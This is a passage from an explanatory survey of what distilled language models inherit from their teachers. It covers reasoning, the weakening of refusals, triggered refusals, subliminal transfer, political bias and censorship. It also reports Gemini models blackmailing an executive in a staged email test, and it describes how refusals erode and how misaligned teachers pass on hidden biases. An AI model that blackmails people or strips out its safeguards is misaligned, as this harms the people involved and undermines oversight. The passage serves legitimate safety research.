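The researchers tried to use this link by choosing, for each training problem, the answer with the most teacher sentences. This raised students' average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing at random. In the experiment with the 2.5-point gain, choosing the longest answer raised scores by 1.7 points, so sentence origin added only 0.8 points.

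Some evidence suggests that the models also change internally. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compared the internal activity of Qwen models before and after fine-tuning and found directions associated with reasoning that were unique to the distilled versions. Strengthening these directions could make a model think longer or more incisively. They don't prove that a model can solve new problems, though, because organizing old skills better might also produce them.

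### How much of the 2023 finding survives

Text from a stronger model can greatly improve a student's mathematics and programming, even on problems the student has not seen, so the Berkeley team's result is wrong if read as a general limit on imitation. More imitation data also helps. When Li, Cao and colleagues used R1 as the teacher, their student's average score rose from 54.2 to 69.4 after 16,000 examples and continued to improve up to 64,000.

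The finding holds up better when limited to what students learn from ordinary chat. Finished answers rarely show how to recover from a mistake, and even training on correct mathematical solutions can make a capable student worse. The team's emphasis on base models also looks right so far, since most students seem to draw heavily on skills from earlier training. None of these experiments shows that reasoning traces fill gaps in a student's factual knowledge, which were the main weakness of the 2023 imitators.

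The biggest change in the later work is that style and capability become harder to separate. A confident tone does not make a chat answer correct, but stopping to check a result in a reasoning trace is both a habit of writing and a way to find errors. A student that copies this habit can become better at mathematics if it can carry out the check. Students trained on shuffled traces learned to write "Wait" but had nothing to check. R1's students inherited both its ability to find good ideas and its tendency to abandon them.

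## Refusals and safeguards

Assistants such as ChatGPT refuse some requests, such as requests for help with identity theft. Unlike a tone or a habit of double-checking, which can appear in almost any answer, a refusal appears only when a user asks for something the model should decline. Ordinary training text contains few such requests, so whether a student learns to decline what its teacher declines depends heavily on the text it is trained on. That text may include refusals, cover only harmless tasks, or come from a teacher whose refusals have been weakened.

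To test refusals, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and usually have another model judge the answers. The unsafe rate is the percentage of requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on the requests and the judge, so it is useful only for comparing models on the same benchmark.

### Training on refusals

Student models learn to refuse fairly easily from text that contains refusals. The LLaMA students trained on ShareGPT conversations in 2023 wrote toxic text less often than ChatGPT did.

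Deliberative alignment teaches the student the reasoning behind a refusal as well as the refusal itself. The developer gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy that covers it, and the model works through the policy before answering. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer, so the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

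In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six assistants on safety reasoning from seven teachers, including several models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers did more damage to the students' general skills. For example, Qwen2.5-14B lost about half its score on knowledge and mathematics questions after learning safety reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

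All the students still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, including some they had learned to refuse but did not refuse every time. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try received a safe one more than half the time.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the student's behaviour before this training. They compared each student's internal states before and after training as it processed the same answer, and found that the states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Choosing the answer with the least similar states out of eight cut the unsafe rate by 28 to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method also worked on students trained with RL after distillation, so RL had not removed the old behaviour.

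The similarity is clearly useful for spotting unsafe answers, but it is weaker evidence of where they come from. Whatever its cause, an ordinary helpful answer will look more like the untrained student's writing than a refusal that reasons about policy will. The selection method also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" the researchers describe.

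### DeepSeek's R1 students

According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek's six student models did not receive the safety training in R1's last round of RL, which used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the students with ordinary assistants of the same sizes and families. Its Chinese benchmark covers topics from discrimination to separatism, so some of the refusals it tests for overlap with state censorship. The responsibility rate in the table measures how often a model handles a risky question responsibly and offers positive guidance. The last column gives the students' results after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and reasoning.

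| Average of six models | Ordinary assistants | R1 students | R1 students after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsibility rate | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about risky content | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |

On average, the losses are modest and the share of harmful answers fell. Most of that drop came from the smallest model, whose rate fell from 15.8% to 7.1%. But the safest models got worse. The ordinary Qwen assistants with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave no harmful answers, while the R1 students of those sizes gave them to about 1% of questions, and the students' responsibility rates were 13 and 11 points lower.

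R1 refused more often than any of its students. Zhang and colleagues report averages with and without R1, which imply that R1 had a refusal rate of about 68% and a responsibility rate of about 67%. The students gained much of R1's mathematical ability, but their refusal rates were no closer to R1's than those of the ordinary assistants.

According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, at least two of the students in the table started from base models, not from the assistants in the first column. The table is therefore not a before-and-after comparison, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as one. A base model has had no training in refusal, so these two students had little refusal behavior to lose. They may even have learned to refuse during distillation, perhaps from the general examples in DeepSeek's training set.

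Yamaguchi and colleagues found a sign that R1 influenced how its students refuse. They took opening sentences from the Llama student's reasoning about a harmful request, started a new trace with one of them and let the model finish. On a question about identity theft, the student nearly always refused if the opening described someone else asking, but usually complied if it presented the question as something the model was trying to figure out. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student, which came from a different model family.

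The researchers suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1. There was no control student, so pretraining could also have given both models the same associations. Either way, treating every prompt as a problem to solve is useful in mathematics but might make a student less likely to refuse.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested erosion more directly in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, starting with students that already refused harmful requests. They distilled a larger assistant from the same family into each of several small Llama, Gemma and Qwen assistants. The prompts came from Dolly, a set of everyday instructions with human-written answers. The loss gave equal weight to matching the human answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

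The researchers varied the prompt template, the formatting around a request. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, while the plain version omits them. The table shows unsafe rates on two benchmarks, with every model tested in the chat format. The last column is for students trained only on the human answers.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Teacher, plain format | Teacher, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
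|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in the chat format made all three students less safe on both benchmarks. On two other benchmarks, the increases were 1.5 to 8.3 points. The students' training data contained no harmful requests, and their teachers were safety-trained assistants.

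The last column suggests that most of the damage is a side effect of fine-tuning rather than something the student inherited from the teacher. Qwen's unsafe rates on both benchmarks, and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, rose about as much without a teacher. The teacher clearly made things worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

Budathoki and colleagues also tested setups in which only the teacher or only the student used the chat template. Unsafe rates stayed within about 2 points of the original. The researchers conclude that the student's format matters most, but the two mixed setups differed by at most about 2 points. The large losses appeared when teacher and student both used the chat template, so the combination seems to matter more than either side alone.

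They suggest training in the plain format and deploying the model in the chat format. Their own further tests make this advice look less safe. When they removed the chat format at test time too, the Gemma student trained on plain text had an unsafe rate of 41.0% on SORRY-Bench, up from 19.9% before training. Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, slightly more than after training in the chat format. Training in the plain format seems partly to move the damage to a format that the main test doesn't cover.

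### Why refusals fade when no example contradicts them

No example in Dolly trains a student either to help with a crime or to refuse. The loss measures only how well the student predicts answers to harmless requests, so training doesn't penalize a change that makes the student more likely to help with harmful ones.

Such a change is likely because the model uses the same weights for harmful and harmless requests. Every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer, so training on thousands of them pushes the student towards giving a helpful answer whatever the user asks. In an invented example, a student refuses 95% of harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 1% of harmless ones. If training divides its odds of refusing any request by eight, its refusal rate on harmless requests drops to about 0.1%, which looks like a small improvement. But its odds of refusing harmful requests fall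 from 19 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so it now refuses only about 70% of them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training in ordinary chat models mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. If training on harmless tasks makes a helpful opening slightly more likely, even when the request is harmful, the model may go on to give the harmful answer. Budathoki and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the effect of chat templates: a model learns to decide whether to refuse when it reaches the markers between the user's turn and its own, and harmless examples in the same format weaken the link between those markers and refusal.

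They also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. After distillation in the chat format, the separation between the two shrank by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. Distillation in the plain format left it almost unchanged. This supports the idea that the students became worse at telling the requests apart, not just more willing to help in general. But Llama had the smallest internal change and the largest increase on HarmBench, so the measure explains only part of the loss.

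### Teachers with weakened refusals

A less safe teacher can also make its student less safe. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to several degrees. Each altered teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and an unaltered copy of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the original teacher's answers to the same prompts.

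The table shows the transfer ratios and the unsafe rates on 100 harmful requests. It leaves out the mildest setting, where the teachers had hardly changed.

| Degree of weakening | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
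| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

In Qwen, the student's unsafe rate rose steadily with the teacher's. The Llama students' rate hardly changed until their teacher was answering almost every harmful request. König and colleagues think this delay came from Llama-2's stronger safety training, but they did not test this.

The control students trained on just as many harmless answers and stayed within 2 points of their teachers, so fine-tuning alone can't explain an unsafe rate of 60%. Something in the altered teacher's text must have contributed, although none of the prompts contained a visibly harmful request. If the answers showed no visible trace of the change, this is subliminal learning. But they may have shown some, such as fewer warnings, which a student could learn in the ordinary way.

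The study has other limits. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so the ratio of 0.25 is more reliable than 0.32. The study did not test teachers altered in some unrelated way, so it cannot show whether any disturbance to the teacher would have the same effect. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, so the results may not apply when one company copies another's model.

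### Refusals tied to a trigger

Some researchers train a model to refuse only when a prompt contains a particular word or string, known as a trigger. The refusal is harmless in itself, and it gives researchers a convenient way to test whether conditional behaviour passes to a student model.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse almost every prompt containing a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The students never saw an example of a triggered refusal. After hard distillation, which uses only the teacher's text, the students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average. The untrained models refused 2.2%, so the refusal behavior had not transferred. After soft distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities, the students refused 20.5% on average, and one Gemma student refused 85.5%.

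That student's trigger was a combination of common words, such as "name" and "many". Ordinary prompts often contain one of them, and the teacher may then give a refusal a slightly higher probability without refusing. If the probability of refusal were 0.5% on each of 100 such prompts, there would be a 61% chance that the sampled answers contained no refusals. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would receive the higher refusal probability for all 100 prompts.

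The students worded their refusals differently from the teacher, so a search for the teacher's exact sentence found none, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

Knowledge behaved differently when Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from two science benchmarks. The students' average scores rose with both methods, even when their training text was only lists of numbers. On one benchmark, the gains were just a few points on a small test. The gain on the other is harder to dismiss, since a small Qwen student trained on number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher scored 56.3%, against 47.4% for a control student. The researchers suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's output broadly, whereas a trigger changes it only when the trigger is present.

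The results change when the training prompts contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a meaningless two-letter string in 150 of 3,000 prompts. When the string came at the end of the prompt, Qwen students refused 62% of triggered prompts after training on the teacher's text, and 95% after training on its probabilities as well. Students trained on human-written answers plus the same 150 refusals refused only about 10%. The ordinary answers therefore affected whether a student learned the rare refusal, perhaps because a related model's text is easier to learn than human writing and leaves the student more capacity to learn the exceptions.

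Llama and Gemma students didn't need the teacher to learn the trigger, since those trained on human answers and the 150 refusals refused 87 to 93% of triggered prompts. The training data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers often refused when the string appeared in the middle of a prompt, but their students, whose training prompts had it only at the end, rarely did. When no training prompt contained the string, no student learned to respond to it specifically.

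Ordinary refusals also have a trigger, which is a harmful request. These experiments suggest that a student trained only on a teacher's answers to coding problems will learn little of its refusal behavior, however reliably the teacher refuses elsewhere. Adding even a modest number of refused requests to the training data may transfer much more of it. The comparison is loose because harmful requests vary far more than a fixed string, and most students already refuse some of them.

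### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to retain those of the original. In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) claim more generally that "capability is more portable than control", so a student can come close to its teacher in useful skill while remaining far from it in refusals and stability. Their paper is purely theoretical, and Anthropic gives no safety measurements for the models it describes.

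Part of the claim is true almost by definition. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that check its answers and systems that watch for suspicious accounts, so a student cannot learn them from the teacher's text.

For refusals, the experiments support a weaker version of the claim. Anthropic reports that the companies mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using tools and acting as an agent. Text that teaches these skills should contain few refusals, and students in the experiments did not learn a conditional refusal from text that never showed it. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals that a student already has. R1's students fit this pattern, since they improved greatly in mathematics but showed no sign of catching up with R1's refusal rate.

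But Anthropic's warning that dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections "stripped out entirely" goes beyond this evidence. R1's students still refused 59% of risky questions, and most of the students that Budathoki and colleagues trained kept most of their refusals. A model may also have had safety training before a company began training it to copy another. Distillation can also pass safeguards on, as it did with the ShareGPT students and with deliberative alignment.

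Developers can also add safety training after distillation without losing much capability. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the R1 students' refusal rate above that of the ordinary assistants. It lowered programming scores by between 0.3 and 4.1 points, while results in mathematics and science were mixed. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) needed only 100 harmful requests. It used a copy of the student altered to refuse everything as the teacher, and applied on-policy distillation to only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing. Qwen2.5-7B's average unsafe rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss in its average score for general skills. Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

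So when a distilled model lacks refusals, it is partly because its developer chose not to add them. The ability to add refusals doesn't help if the developer doesn't want them, and safety training on one set of requests may not cover the dangerous skills a student model has just acquired. These benchmarks also don't test what a model does as an agent, which is the kind of work the copying companies wanted from Claude.

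## Political opinions and state censorship

Assistants from different developers refuse much the same harmful requests, so a student's refusals are weak evidence of which model it imitated. Political answers are better evidence when the teacher's answers are unusual. Most assistants, including ChatGPT, lean somewhat to the left on political tests, so a student's left-leaning answers are weak evidence too. But several Chinese models respond more distinctively, refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeating their government's position on Taiwan. This makes results on censorship easier to interpret than results on ordinary political opinions, for which there is little controlled evidence.

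### Students of OpenAI's chat models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families on two datasets of text from OpenAI's models. One was Alpaca, and the other was WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. They then asked the fine-tuned models 550 questions, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, on 11 topics including immigration and abortion. The models gave open-ended answers, and GPT-4o classified each one as supportive, neutral or opposed.

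On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. The datasets differed in the same way, with 72% of WildChat's examples on the 11 topics being neutral and 67% of Alpaca's being supportive.

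So the students took on the stance of their training text, which isn't quite the same as taking on the teacher's opinions. Both teachers belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, yet their students differed, perhaps because Alpaca's prompts are mostly short tasks and WildChat's come from real conversations. Alpaca's supportive answers may also reflect a habit of agreeing rather than a view about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues did not train control students on human answers to the same prompts, which would have helped separate these possibilities.

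They also report that later preference training, which pushes a model towards the better of two answers, hardly changes what SFT established. Not all of their figures fit this. On climate change, one such method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration.

### Problems with political questionnaires

Most studies of models' politics use fixed questionnaires instead of open-ended questions. The best known is the Political Compass Test, in which respondents say whether they agree with each of 62 statements. It scores them on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian.

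*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes earlier work in which models reversed their answers when researchers forced them to choose one of the test's options, and changed them again after slight rewording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) averaged over 300 prompt configurations to get around this. The larger assistants still came out mostly on the libertarian left, but their economic lean was modest. Depending on the model, 50 to 71% of answers to the economic statements leaned left, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

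Comparing a student with its base model can also mislead, because base models often answer questions incoherently, and incoherent answers average out to the centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models were close to neutral and that their instruction-tuned versions were further left, in all three open-weight families it tested. The fine-tuning text may not explain all of that difference. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also placed base models near the centre on questionnaires, but it found a very mild left lean in them with three other methods.

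Suppose a base model leans left in 70% of its coherent answers, but answers coherently only a fifth of the time and otherwise picks left or right at random. It will give left-leaning answers 54% of the time and appear centrist. Fine-tuning that only taught it to answer coherently would raise the figure to 70%. The model would then seem to have inherited its teacher's politics, a mistake that comparison with a control student would reveal.

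### Political bias in synthetic data

Student models readily learn opinions that their training text states openly. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a model fine-tuned on conservative magazines and books and on right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to write. It moved right on all four political tests. GPT-3.5 does not normally write from a conservative viewpoint, so RightWingGPT learned the views in the text rather than its teacher's usual views. *PoliTune* (2024) used synthetic instructions to move Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B left or right.

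It is more surprising if a student picks up a teacher's politics from text about something else. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test of this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took US survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on various mixtures of the two parties' answers. They then chose pairs of these models as teachers. In each pair, counting only answers that matched one party's, one teacher gave the Democrats' answer about three quarters of the time and the other about a quarter of the time.

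Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks: pronoun puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. Small base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on the answers. Students of the more Democratic teacher gave more Democratic survey answers than students of the more Republican one. The researchers found a gap in the expected direction for every benchmark and every student model, and also for teachers that differed along religious or educational lines.

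The two students in each comparison had the same base model and the same prompts, so neither a lean from pretraining nor practice with the format can explain the gap. One teacher might instead have learned a habit such as preferring the first option in a list, which its student then copied into the survey. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap also appeared after training on mathematics, where the teacher wrote out a solution and had no options to choose from. This answers the objection well, although a gap that is always in the expected direction may still be small. Transfer was weakest in the Qwen student.

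The pronoun puzzles produced the oddest result. All three students learned something about their teacher's politics from the answers, but after distillation they still scored about 50% on the puzzles, which is what guessing would give.

The teachers amplified the political leanings in their training data. One trained on 60% Democratic answers gave Democratic answers 72% of the time.

Stereotypes may transfer differently from party politics. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), fine-tuning on text from an ordinary teacher made students less biased. Text from a misaligned teacher, prompted to favour a particular stereotype, made them more biased even though it contained no explicit bias. The effect was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same model family. The attack was deliberate, so the result is a poor guide to what an unmodified chatbot would pass on by accident.

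### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1's students

Teacher models differ greatly on Chinese politics. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none. The test is not neutral, since Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and a model had to acknowledge the island's self-government to pass. Still, a trait that is nearly universal in one teacher and absent in another is well suited to an experiment on inheritance.

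*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's censorship barely transfers to the models distilled from it, although Ko cites the study as evidence that it does transfer. The study collected 10,030 English prompts, most from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning on these prompts and gave a stock statement, such as that Taiwan has always been part of China. Occasionally it refused outright.

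DeepSeek's six student models censored between 0.15 and 0.30% of the same prompts. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, so R1's rate is 100% by construction. This selection matters little here, because R1 also censored more than 90% of a fresh set of questions on each of 86 out of 96 topics. The transfer ratio is therefore close to zero.

The students' training set, mostly mathematics and code, probably explains much of this. DeepSeek-V3, whose training data supplied some of the general examples, censored only 13% of the 10,030 prompts. R1 trained on the same set, so it may have acquired most of its censorship in the last round of RL, which its students did not go through. If so, the model that generated the students' training text was less censored than the released R1.

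Naseh and colleagues also counted only refusals and stock statements as censorship. If a student model had reasoned at length and then played down the Tiananmen Square killings in its own words, they would have counted it as uncensored.

One experiment showed that censorship transfers very easily when the training text contains it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the thousand reasoning examples from the s1 project and a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, but it also began to censor other Chinese topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions.

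So few examples were enough because nothing else in the training text contradicted them. A student model easily learns the wrong name for itself for the same reason.

### Two experiments from July 2026

Naseh and colleagues added the censored answers deliberately. Two experiments published in July 2026 tested whether censorship can pass through text unrelated to China, with opposite results.

In one experiment, an independent researcher trained Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to 20,000 general prompts of the kind developers use to build assistants. The researcher tested the models on 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, taken from the test set used in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Another model counted how many documented facts each answer actively denied. Qwen denied about 44% of them, and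 Llama before this training denied about 1%. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as containing anything sensitive about China. Llama trained on the remaining examples still denied about 35% of the facts.

In the other, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla of CTGT, a San Francisco company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, 2026). They wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four American models scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The measure is the gap between the two scores in a pair, so a model that avoids all grim subjects equally has a gap of zero.

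| | Qwen to Llama | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 3 billion parameters, base model | 120 billion parameters, trained assistant |
| Training text | Answers to 20,000 general prompts | Corrections to financial reasoning |
| Measure | Documented facts denied | Extra censorship on Chinese subjects |
| Teacher | 44% | 45.5 points |
| Student before | 1% | 0.4 points |
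| Student after | 35% | −1.4 points |

The right-hand column covers the 76 pairs on core political subjects. The other 76 were about economic events, such as a run on Chinese village banks, and the teacher's gap on those was only about 19 points. CTGT also had a good control, a copy of GPT-OSS trained in the same way on its own corrected answers, which had a gap of 0.3 points. The transfer ratio is −0.04, effectively zero.

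For Llama, the ratio is nearly 0.8 if an honest teacher and its student would both deny 1 to 5% of the facts. But the untrained base model is an unreliable baseline, because a model that rambles will deny few facts, while a small one that has just learned to answer confidently may deny some out of ignorance. If an honest teacher's student denied 20%, the ratio would be about 0.4, which would still be substantial.

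CTGT has a commercial interest in its result. It sells distilled models to financial firms, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* reports that such firms hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model. According to Semafor, the models CTGT sells have no Chinese teacher. The company has also published its prompts, scoring rules and code. The number is probably sound, but it is less clear how far it generalizes.

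### Why the results might differ

CTGT's training data was extremely narrow. In *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that the method finds the point where the student's reasoning goes wrong, inserts a hint, and trains on about 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. According to a critic in the thread who quotes the company's article, there were 176 such examples. The Llama student trained on more than a hundred times as many examples, which were whole answers on all sorts of subjects. Several commenters thought such narrow training made CTGT's result obvious, and the founder agreed that the company had expected it.

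General prompts also include politics unrelated to China. Qwen's answers about protest, national unity or the duties of the press might favour governments, which a classifier for China-related topics would miss. A student trained on them could then apply the same attitude to Tiananmen. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) provides some support for this kind of generalization. Its Music-Right model, fine-tuned on seemingly harmless data, scored in the right-wing authoritarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

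But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's R1 students trained on far more general examples than the Llama student did, yet showed almost no censorship. Narrow text can also pass on opinions, since Liu and colleagues' students picked them up from school mathematics.

Liu and colleagues' students were all base models, like the Llama student, whereas GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's assistant training. A base model has no settled way of answering political questions. If its only assistant training is 20,000 of Qwen's answers, it may also behave like Qwen on subjects those answers never mention. GPT-OSS had already learned an answer about Tiananmen, and there was nothing in corrections to a bond calculation to change it. But assistant training doesn't stop a model from learning censorship from direct examples, since the Qwen student that learned to censor Taiwan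 from 30 answers had already been through it.

Size may also contribute, because a 3-billion-parameter model has learned less about Chinese history than one with 120 billion, and what it has learned may be easier to override. The two measures could also give different results for the same student. A student that had learned to defend governments in general would deny facts about Tiananmen, but it would also soften its account of the Holodomor, so CTGT's matched pairs would cancel out much of the effect. The choice of measure could matter for the R1 students in particular. Nobody knows how many facts they would deny on the 90 questions, but this would be easy to test because DeepSeek has published the models.

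### Adding honest answers

Deleting examples could not have helped the Llama student, because there were only four to delete. The researcher instead wrote 660 new prompts about China and added the answers to Qwen's original 20,000. When Qwen answered the new prompts too, the student denied 48% of the facts in the test, about as many as its teacher. When Google's Gemma-3-27B answered them honestly, the student denied only about 5%.

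The added answers made up about 3% of the training text, and they outweighed any slant in the other 97%. This fits the Taiwan experiment, in which a similar share of censored answers had the opposite effect. A developer still has to know which subject to cover, because honest answers about China would not necessarily correct a slant on another subject that nobody had thought to test.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

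To separate the effect of the training text's breadth from that of the student's prior training, researchers could use one censoring teacher and two students of the same size, such as Llama-3.2-3B and the assistant that Meta built from it. Separate copies of each student would train on equal amounts of the teacher's general answers, its general answers with all politics removed, or its financial reasoning. Control students would train on an honest teacher's answers to the same prompts. Researchers would then test every student with both the fact-denial test and CTGT's matched pairs.

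If breadth matters more, both students should stay honest after training on the financial text. If prior training matters more, the base model should start denying facts even after the financial text, while the assistant should stay honest even after the general answers. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the base model would pick up at least a little from the financial text. CTGT plans a different test, with a Chinese teacher and a Chinese student such as Qwen. Its results will be harder to interpret because the base version of Qwen3.5-9B already shows a good deal of censorship before any distillation.

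The version with all politics removed may be the most informative. Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente have begun follow-up experiments on the Llama result, and their early work points to general political content as a possible cause. If removing that content reduced the denials to the control student's level, the student would have learned Qwen's attitude from examples that a better filter could catch. If the denials persisted, the cause would have to be text with no visible connection to politics, which would be hard to explain because the teacher and student have different base models.

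## Inherited faults such as date confusion, distress and blackmail

The researcher whose Llama student learned to deny facts about Tiananmen was trying to reproduce a Google result with public models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, an informal report from June 2026, examines three faults of the Gemini models. The models doubt that the year is 2026, sound distressed when a user keeps rejecting their answers, and blackmail someone in a staged test. The interpretability team wanted to know where in training these faults came from, and why deleting the examples that showed them worked so badly.

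The team focused on SFT because of its previous report, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team had given the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash their usual SFT but no RL, and found that the resulting models behaved much like the released ones on a range of safety tests. It does not claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

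### Measuring the faults

To measure date confusion, the team asked models to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often a model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measures the distress that language models express. A user sets a task, often a number puzzle with no solution, and rejects every answer. Another model then scores the emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. One reply that scored 6 included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, while every non-Google model tested did so in less than 1%. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

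The blackmail test is a modified version of one by Anthropic. The model runs an email account at an invented company and finds messages about an executive's affair. In one common version, its instructions are to serve American interests, and the company's new plans conflict with that goal. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair.

A model grades the responses in all three tests. When Soligo and colleagues had a second model rescore 260 replies for distress, 78% of its scores were within a point of the first model's. That is close enough for comparing averages, but not for trusting any single score. The blackmail scenario is also highly contrived, as the Google team acknowledges, so a model that blackmails the invented executive may be playing a role in what it takes to be fiction.

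### Changing only who wrote the answers

The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and collected four sets of answers to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original OLMo set, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM 5.1. The team then trained a copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set. The four students had the same starting weights and prompts, so each serves as a control for the others. The team also tested the teachers themselves, along with GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote none of the training answers.

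Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Flash showed both after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on OLMo's, and the students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low as their teachers did. But students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. Google DeepMind takes this difference as a sign that students do not simply absorb their teachers' traits.

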